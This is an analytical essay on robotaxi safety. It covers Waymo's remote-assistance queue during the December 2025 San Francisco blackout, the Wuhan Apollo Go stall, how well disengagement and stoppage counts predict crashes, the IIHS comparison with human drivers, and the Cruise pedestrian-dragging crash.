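Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. About half of the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

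The ratio doesn't show how busy the assistants are, because that depends on how often the cars ask for help, which all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose. Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit. Its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. If each answer took a full minute, the assistants could answer at most about one request every 6 miles, or about one a mile if each took 10 seconds. The true rate may be far lower.

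Critics have paid more attention to the delay in the connection. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 40 km/h travels almost 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal if someone in Manila were steering it, but matters much less when the car has already stopped and is waiting for help. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the time the assistant needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so the assistant accounts for most of the delay. When many cars request help at once, the wait for a free assistant can be longer than both the connection delay and the assistant's response time.

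Waymo says that a car that loses its connection completely can keep driving safely until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A general network failure should therefore result in parked cars rather than blocked lanes, if there is somewhere to park.

### Wrong advice beside a school bus

All the companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. According to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an NTSB investigation casts doubt on this. The investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

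Waymo's safeguard probably works better when an assistant suggests a path than when an assistant answers a question about the scene. If a cyclist is in the suggested path, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But if the car requests help because it can't interpret the scene, it may have no independent way to notice that the answer is wrong. The senator's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether the images had arrived late. Neither a missing licence nor a delay would necessarily explain the mistake, since a licensed driver with a perfect connection can also misread a scene.

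The case also shows that proceeding, like waiting, can be a mistake. An assistant hurrying to clear a queue of stopped cars would have less time to check for a stop sign.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Drivers in California must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns.

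Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for an answer. In its later filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said that the volume of these requests eventually slowed the replies and left some cars standing at junctions.

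The city gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals, which its cars cross without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to spend time moving it |
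| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance receives a call, then meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking the route to a fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of stopped robotaxis than at any other time of the day |

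The car at the substation doesn't fit Waymo's explanation well. It was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, when Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals. It may have stopped because of the smoke, the fire engines or the traffic, but neither account gives a cause.

Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended the service. It let passengers finish their trips, and told other cars to park before returning them to its depots in waves. A car heading to a parking space or depot might still have to cross several dark junctions, and could send a confirmation request at each one. Some of the evening reports may also have concerned cars that had already been stuck for an hour.

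### What the different counts measure

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed that its stoppage figures were confidential. Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed some of them but reserved the right to keep its regular quarterly data secret.

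Other figures come from the city's filing and from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March (SFCTA, 2026).

| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm | 829 | Waymo |
| Their stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that someone had to retrieve | At least 63 | SFCTA |
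| Separate robotaxi incidents reported to the city between 2 pm and midnight | 42 | SFMTA |
| Incidents in which a Waymo car blocked a city transit vehicle | 7 | SFMTA |
| Fire department responses affected | 3 | SFMTA |

SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is actually the number of stops. The 829 cars averaged almost two stops each, though some may have had none. The stops would total 53 hours if each had lasted exactly two minutes. The true total must be higher, but Waymo has not published their durations.

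The figure of 1,593 uses a definition that the CPUC adopted in 2024. A "stoppage event" is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, including advice from a remote assistant. Waymo argues that this overstates the problem. Some of the cars were waiting in ordinary traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, and only an expert review of each case could establish whether a car needed the advice it received.

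The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, thinks the definition is too narrow. A car that blocks a junction for 90 seconds doesn't count, although it can cause a long queue when the traffic lights are out. Both objections are reasonable. The number is a fair measure of how often Waymo's cars stood still for a long time, but a poor one of how much disruption they caused.

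The California DMV's new count of immobilizations would have left out more than 96 per cent of the stops, because they ended when the car drove on by itself. It would also have left out some of the cars that needed retrieval, because they had parked out of the flow of traffic. The DMV might therefore have recorded a day with almost 1,600 long stops as a few dozen immobilizations.

San Francisco recorded 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted each incident once, however many people called about it, and left out complaints that gave no location. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one robotaxi. City staff were also too busy to record everything; the transit control centre, for instance, heard of more blockages over the radio than it wrote down. The count of 42 is therefore a minimum, and the recorded incidents probably over-represent the stops that caused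 the most trouble.

### How a queue of requests builds up

Remote assistance can fall behind quickly, as this example with invented request rates shows. Suppose 70 assistants each handle one request a minute. If 800 cars each ask for help every two minutes, they send 400 requests a minute, and the backlog initially grows by 330 a minute.

The backlog eventually stops growing, because a car that is waiting for help doesn't send another request. By then, about 590 of the 800 cars are in the queue, assistants are handling 70 more, and only 140 are driving. Each car waits more than 8 minutes before an assistant gets to its request.

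The next table shows how the wait changes with the assistants' speed and with how long each car drives before it requests help again. The figures are for a steady flow of requests, and random bunching would add a little to each.

| Driving time between requests | Time to answer one request | Wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 60 seconds | 8.4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
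| 2 minutes | 10 seconds | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 60 seconds | 0.4 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 60 seconds | Almost none |

Assistants can handle a wide range of conditions without noticeable delay, but once requests exceed their capacity, the wait quickly reaches several minutes. This may be why Waymo saw no warning in smaller power cuts, when it says the same procedure worked.

The real load was probably well below 400 requests a minute. If all 7,000 dark-signal crossings had taken place between noon and 5:55 pm, they would have averaged about 20 a minute. Seventy assistants could have dealt with that number at a minute each, even if every car had asked for confirmation every time. The overload must therefore have had some further cause, and there are several candidates:

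- The requests may have come in a short burst. If all 7,000 crossings had occurred within one hour, they would have averaged 117 a minute.
- Fewer than 70 people may have been available. The same pool serves all of Waymo's cities, only some assistants have the certification for a given type of request, and the figure of 70 dates from two months after the power cut.
- Each answer may have taken longer than usual, since a crowded junction without lights is hard to judge through a camera.
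- Cars may have sent many other requests, about traffic jams and erratic drivers, for example.

Stopped cars may also have created work for the assistants by blocking each other. A Stanford CIS commentary noted that this was happening to some robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars before others could move. The taxi workers' filing includes a photograph of at least ten Waymo cars on a street that leads to a stop sign, with no traffic light that could have gone dark. Traffic or a single stopped car at the front could explain that line better than ten separate requests for confirmation.

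Waymo has not disclosed the number of requests, the response times or how many cars were left waiting for an answer, so outsiders can't tell which of these causes mattered most. Waymo also does not say in its filing whether overloaded or unpowered mobile-phone masts delayed the requests or answers. It mentions that its facilities lost power, but does not mention any car with a flat battery.

### A rule that no longer suited the fleet

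The software seems to have recognised most of the dark signals and been able to cross them, but at some it still waited for confirmation because Waymo had programmed it to. These waits cause little disruption with a few dozen cars but can cause gridlock with several hundred. Waymo described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment, which it was now adapting to the size of its fleet.

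Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That is mostly right, since Waymo had too few people to handle the load and was slow to take its cars off the road. But Waymo also designed the software to make a car wait in a junction for a reply. A car that crossed cautiously after 30 seconds without an answer, or pulled over before the junction, would have depended less on the number of staff.

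The record doesn't give the reason for each request. A hand-written rule may have required confirmation in certain conditions, or a learned model may have reported low confidence. In the second case, machine learning contributed to the stop, even if the model classified the signal correctly. Banerjee and colleagues would probably have filed the stops under machine learning and design in either case. That label would hide the most important practical cause, the shortage of assistants.

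### Fire engines, ambulances and buses

In the most serious delay in the city's records, a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance near Natoma Street and 7th Street. The ambulance had set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 to ask Waymo to remove the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not describe the effect on the patient.

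At 5:32 pm, firefighters were called to a burning building near Grant Avenue. The first crew reached it within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another crew on the way. By then, the city had sent Waymo two electronic messages asking it to keep its cars out of the area. A dispatcher who tried to have the car moved was still on hold at 5:53.

Firefighters have a set procedure for a robotaxi in their path, and each step takes someone away from the emergency. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that doesn't work, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls to a firefighter, who drives it away.

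San Francisco documented at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved stalled robotaxis, while Waymo knew of only two. Poor records on either side may explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, Waymo's own staff or contractors must have carried out most of the 63 or more retrievals. At the March hearing, the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, nevertheless complained that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

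All seven blockages of transit vehicles involved stationary Waymo cars, and one delayed a bus or tram by 41 minutes. A human driver could also have blocked the tracks that evening, but a tram driver can usually tell a human driver to move.

Waymo's telephone line failed at the same time as its remote assistance. City dispatchers rang the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's chief executive himself, five times in three hours, with the locations of stranded cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

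The hotline had already failed before the power cut made the problem worse. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. More capable driving software would have reduced the number of calls, but the city would still have needed someone at Waymo to answer the rest.

### Waymo's answers and remedies

At the hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption. Its incident manager, Sam Cooper, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said the company had not cancelled trips at once because its usual practice is to take passengers to their destinations. Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when the power would return, which were too optimistic.

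The company has changed both its software and its procedures:

- Staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.
- Waymo can mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.
- Hotline staff receive more training, and a triage system puts the most urgent problems first.

Marking the area is probably the most effective of these, because it reduces the number of requests. In the illustration, cars that sent a request every 20 minutes instead of every 2 would hardly have had to wait. But it also lets cars cross many junctions without a human check, so its safety depends on how well they judge dark junctions on their own. The taxi workers' filing quotes onlookers who said that some Waymo cars drove through dark junctions without stopping. These remarks come from social media and are unverified, but Waymo could check them against its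 own recordings.

The remedy is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake could damage roads, start fires and disable the mobile network at the same time, and the cars would then need help with many different problems. Koopman told Reuters that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). San Francisco made a similar request to the CPUC, asking that companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with the city and share the number, duration and location of stoppages.

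Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current proceedings. That is hard to accept, because the company's cars delayed an ambulance and firefighters. At the hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars each remote assistant covers or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, the city cannot check the company's assurance that the next large power cut will go better.

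Tesla used the event to argue for its own approach. Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 filing, the company claimed its California ride service is more reliable than Waymo's. Tesla's service has human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators, and a person at the wheel can drive through a dark junction. Because the comparison is between a supervised car and an unsupervised one, it is little evidence of which company has the better driving system.

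### A hundred cars stop at once in Wuhan

Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to stall in Wuhan at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). At least 100 cars stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

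A passenger named Lu described being stuck in the middle of a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. The car's emergency call system repeatedly disconnected him, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Passengers could open the doors, but a traffic policeman said some were afraid to get out because of the traffic. Waymo also lets its passengers leave if they judge it best, though it advises them to stay in their seats with their belts fastened, and neither option is safe on a fast road.

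The police reported no injuries. But *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos that appear to show other vehicles hitting some of the stationary cars.

The police blamed a "system failure" while the investigation was still open. This could mean a fault in Baidu's central servers, a bad software update, a lost network connection or something else the cars had in common. Caixin Global describes the stops as a safety response to the suspected failure. If so, each car may have stopped as its designers intended, although the middle of a ring road is a poor place to stop.

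Separate perception errors are a very unlikely explanation. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour, an average of one would stop per hour, and 100 would almost never stop in the same hour. The cars in Wuhan must have shared a cause. In San Francisco, the shared cause was outside the company, in the dark streets, and most of the cars started moving again as assistants worked through the queue. More assistants would have shortened the wait there, but they might have made no difference in Wuhan if the failure had also cut the cars off from them.

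## What shutdowns say about the risk of a crash

A shutdown count would be a good measure of safety if fleets that shut down more often also crashed more often. Whether they do depends partly on events that the count leaves out. At any moment on the road, a driving system is in one of four situations:

| | The system stops driving | The system keeps driving |
|---|---|---|
| It has made an error | A safety driver brakes because the car has lost track of a bus and is accelerating towards it | A robotaxi enters a lane that road workers have closed with cones |
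| It has made no error | A safety driver takes over for a fire engine that the car would have let through | Ordinary driving |

Shutdown counts include only the events in which the system stops driving. A lower count can mean that the system made fewer errors or that it failed to detect more of them, and only crash data can show which.

### One accident for every 127 disengagements

Banerjee and colleagues calculated one accident for every 127 disengagements, based on 5,328 disengagements and the 42 accidents that companies reported over the same period. They write that disengagements led to all 42 accidents. But *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites the same study as finding that only 23 per cent of the accidents involved a disengagement. That would be about 10 accidents, or one for roughly every 530 disengagements. Favarò and colleagues, using slightly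 later data, found one accident for every 178 disengagements.

The average also hides large differences between companies. The rates in this table are calculated from the totals in Banerjee and colleagues' paper, which also include one Uber accident with no corresponding mileage.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Accidents | Accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
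| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 0.4 | 25 | 24 |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 24 | 1 | 179 |
| Cruise | 10,015 | 28 | 14 | 1,398 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 29 | 1 | 51 |
| Tesla | 550 | 331 | 0 | 0 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 564 | 0 | 0 |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 1,078 | 0 | 0 |

Bosch's cars disengaged about 2,500 times as often per mile as Waymo's and had no accidents, but they drove too few miles for this to show much. At Waymo's accident rate, Bosch could have expected only 0.05 accidents over that distance. A better comparison is between Cruise and Delphi, whose cars disengaged almost equally often. Cruise's accident rate was about 28 times Delphi's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Cruise tested in San Francisco, so heavier traffic may explain much of the difference.

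Waymo's record over time is also evidence against using the disengagement rate to predict accidents. Between the first reporting year and the second, its disengagements per mile fell by 76 per cent, but its accidents rose from 21 to 25 per million miles. If its accident rate had fallen by the same percentage as its disengagement rate, Waymo would have had about 3 accidents in the second year instead of 16.

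A likely reason is that takeovers and accidents usually have different causes. A safety driver usually takes over because of something the test car is doing, whereas most of the reported accidents were slow collisions in which someone else ran into the test car. Better software can reduce takeovers without doing much to stop other drivers from hitting the car.

### What happened before 168 crashes

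Song and colleagues read 233 Californian collision reports from 2019 and earlier and kept the 168 in which the car was driving itself before the crash or disengagement. They turned each description into a chain of events, such as "the test car stops", "another vehicle passes on the right" and "the other vehicle hits the test car". Of these chains, 41 included a disengagement.

To find the causes of those 41, the researchers looked for the same events in the companies' annual disengagement reports. Some were missing, so they relied on the collision report for these. The official counts therefore left out even some disengagements that happened just before a crash.

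| Cause of the disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Precaution by the safety driver | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement of the test car | 3 |
| Planned test | 2 |
| Error by the safety driver | 1 |

Song and colleagues state that perception, hardware or software problems caused none of the 41, but the categories can't show that machine-learning errors do not lead to crashes. "Precaution" describes the driver's worry but not what the car was doing. Waymo also used "reckless road user" in its log for the Mountain View crash, in which the prototype's stop-and-start movement confused the driver behind. Boggs and colleagues would have classified an unwanted movement like this under planning. The companies whose cars had crashed wrote all the descriptions, and they had good reasons not to volunteer their own faults.

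In 68 per cent of the 41 chains, the collision came immediately after the disengagement. The sample includes only crashes and leaves out takeovers that prevented one, so this figure is not the probability that a disengagement ends in a crash.

In the published chains, the test car hit something, rather than being hit, in 10 of the 168 crashes. Nine of those 10 crashes included a disengagement, compared with only 32 of the other 158. The safety driver may have taken over too late to prevent a collision that the software was about to cause, or may have caused it by swerving. The reports don't show which, but these few cases are probably the most useful for studying handovers.

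### Fifteen to 4,000 times worse than people

Banerjee and colleagues claim that human drivers were 15 to 4,000 times less likely than automated vehicles to have an accident over the same distance. The range covers the four companies with data on both accidents and mileage, and both ends are unsound.

The paper divides each company's median disengagement rate per car by the number of disengagements per accident, then compares the result with a human rate of one accident per 500,000 miles. For Nissan, this gives 0.0003057 accidents per mile against 0.000002 for human drivers, a ratio of 153. The paper prints 15.285, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, and this became the lower end of the range.

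The upper end comes from Cruise alone. The researchers' method gives Cruise 8.8 accidents per 1,000 miles, but the company had 14 accidents in 10,015 miles, or 1.4 per 1,000. The next table compares the researchers' ratios with those from dividing accidents by miles.

| Company | Published ratio to human drivers | Ratio from accidents divided by miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 21 | 12 |
| Delphi | 23 | 25 |
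| Nissan | 15 | 90 |
| Cruise | 4,422 | 699 |

The paper's human baseline is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. According to a footnote, the baseline covers only crashes on highways and freeways, while companies had to report any crash on any road. California's rule also set no minimum for damage, so companies had to report even a crash that only scratched a bumper.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in four American cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways, twice the rate that Banerjee and colleagues assumed. They also judged that only 22 per cent of the crashes that companies reported for Level 4 vehicles were serious enough for an ordinary person to have told the police.

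If the same 22 per cent share applied to Waymo's 25 early accidents, five or six would remain, or about 5 per million miles, which is close to the human rate. This estimate is rough because the share comes from later cars in other places, but it removes nearly all of a twentyfold difference. An earlier study by Teoh and Kidd, which also allowed for the police-reporting threshold, put the crash rate of Google's test cars 64 per cent below that of human drivers. Safety drivers in these early test cars prevented some crashes, so neither result measures the software alone.

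### Driverless taxis against human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis provide much better data, since nobody on board can take over. Its latest comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Counting crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer with an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or worse.

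Waymo also reports the first result as 841 fewer injury crashes. This implies that its cars had about 185, compared with the roughly 1,026 predicted by the human benchmark. If we account only for random variation in the 185, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is about 79 to 84 per cent. Chance therefore adds little uncertainty to the result for crashes causing any injury, and the choice of benchmark matters more.

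Waymo's staff have published earlier versions of this work in peer-reviewed journals, including a 2024 paper that found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. Peer reviewers can check the method, but Waymo still chooses the comparison, so the independent IIHS study is especially useful.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records for Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents, of which they excluded 241 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, involved manual driving or lacked a usable description. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles.

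| Type of crash | Waymo, crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hitting the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
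| Cyclist involved | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's injury crashes were thus 81 per cent less frequent, almost the same reduction as in the company's own analysis. But Waymo's figures work out to 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.8 for human drivers, and both rates are about two and a half times those of IIHS. This is probably because Waymo counts any reported injury and its researchers add an estimate of unreported human crashes. Since the two teams measured different things and still arrived at similar ratios, a large error in either ratio is less likely.

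The weakest part of the IIHS method is the judgement about which crashes a person would have reported. Federal records contain 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that met the study's other conditions, and counting them all would give Waymo a crash rate 1.8 times the human rate. But for the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have to have been wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded. That many errors seems unlikely, especially since the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

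Injuries are also harder to compare, because almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to hurt. The records also don't show whether anyone was injured in seven of the crashes. Counting all seven as injuries lowers the reduction from 81 to 72 per cent. If the empty cars' crashes had also caused injuries as often as the others, the reduction would be about 61 per cent, which is still large.

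Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from the human figures, which weakens the common objection, made by Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, that Waymo's cars did not use highways. They could not adjust for speed limits, though. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so Waymo probably drove on slower streets. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make today's streets safer, but not for deciding whether they drive as well as a careful person.

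Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent below it in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, which give an interval of about 4 to 56 per cent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

We can conclude little about deaths from either study. Human drivers in the IIHS data had one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

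### Crash reports without miles

The federal records come from the Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021 but does not require them to report miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their cars' crash rates.

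Raw crash totals can be misleading when mileage changes. In the IIHS study, police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles because mileage grew faster than the number of crashes.

The totals are also hard to compare over time. The regulator raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may just mean that companies no longer have to report minor damage.

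The order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the system stops driving, but the data do not show whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control at the moment of impact. Teoh and colleagues had to work this out from written descriptions, many of them partly redacted, and they recommend that the regulator add a separate entry for it. With that entry and mileage for every company, researchers could calculate how often a crash follows a handover.

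### Errors without a shutdown

Recalls provide the clearest recent examples of driving systems that failed to stop when they should have. For robotaxis, a recall is usually a software update.

Waymo cars in Texas drove past school buses that had their stop signs out while children were getting off, according to BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer*, and the company recalled its software. In at least one such case, a remote assistant had given the car wrong information. Waymo cars have also driven through dangerous flood water, as Wilkins (2026) mentions in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

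AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises two more recalls that Waymo filed on the same day in November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated the software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision.

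The other recall follows a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The car had apparently recognised the signal but stopped following it once the officer was hidden. The TUM van made a similar error when it lost track of the bus.

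Recall papers describe incidents that someone noticed and don't record how many cones, officers and school buses the cars handled correctly. They show that such errors occur, but not how common they are.

The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how often errors end in a crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to 5 of its 64 driverless crashes and possibly to 5 others, or one such crash for every 5 to 10 million miles. Waymo's test cars disengaged at least 260 times as often in 2025. The software, routes and years differ, so the ratio is only indicative, but it suggests that the great majority of test disengagements would not have ended in a police-reportable crash that was mainly the car's fault. Some disengagements may still have prevented such a crash, but the totals don't show which.

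### Harm from stopping

Engineers cannot safely set every monitor to its most sensitive level, because stopping can cause harm. The quality of the evidence varies widely across the kinds of harm.

Rear-end crashes are the best-measured type. In Song and colleagues' study, the most common pattern, at 40 per cent of crashes, was that the test car had stopped before someone hit it. In the IIHS study, 28 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars were stationary before the impact. Critics could take these shares as proof that automated cars make collisions more likely by stopping where a person would not.

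Driverless Waymo cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than human drivers were, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Being hit from behind makes up a large share of Waymo's crashes mainly because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds. But the rate covers all stops, most of them probably at red lights or in queues, so a small number of needless stops could be much more dangerous than average without noticeably changing it. To measure that danger, researchers would need to know why the car had stopped before each collision and how often it made needless stops that ended safely.

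Delays to emergency crews have been counted for only one unusual day, the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, and the rest of the public record consists of individual cases. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026. It adds that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must send to the federal government. Waymo's comparison with human drivers therefore leaves them out. A two-minute delay can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding, but official statistics would attribute the patient's outcome to the shooting.

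Stranded passengers and blocked traffic are also known mainly from news reports. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched the fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymo's cars blocked junctions as the crowd left, and that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks. A passenger in one of them said it smelled of burning before it stalled at the next junction. Her trip included both an error without a timely shutdown and a shutdown in a bad place.

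Companies often call such situations edge cases, meaning ones too unusual to have planned for. A federal regulator rejected the term in a letter that July, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme". A fleet of nearly 4,000 cars will encounter them regularly. To find out whether robotaxis obstruct ambulances more often than human drivers do, cities would have to record every blocked emergency response, the minutes lost and the kind of vehicle in the way, and compare the totals with the miles each kind of vehicle drives.

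## Designing the fallback

A fallback can injure someone even when the car carries it out as programmed. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a collision as a safety measure, to take it out of traffic.

### The Cruise crash

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's partly redacted report with the CPUC, together with a review of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two documents.

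At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
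| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The car hits her, and the software registers a side collision | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her | Up to 12 km/h |
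| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop | – |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

Before the first impact, the Cruise car had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But its software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman if it had issued a braking command when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It issued the command about half a second later.

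Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without investigating. The first conclusion deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as Bryant Walker Smith pointed out for Stanford CIS. Koopman also advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The findings about the second movement are easier to believe because they count against the company.

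### What the fallback inherited

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), its software directed a car to stay put or pull over after a collision depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over, which Exponent identified as the root cause of the dragging.

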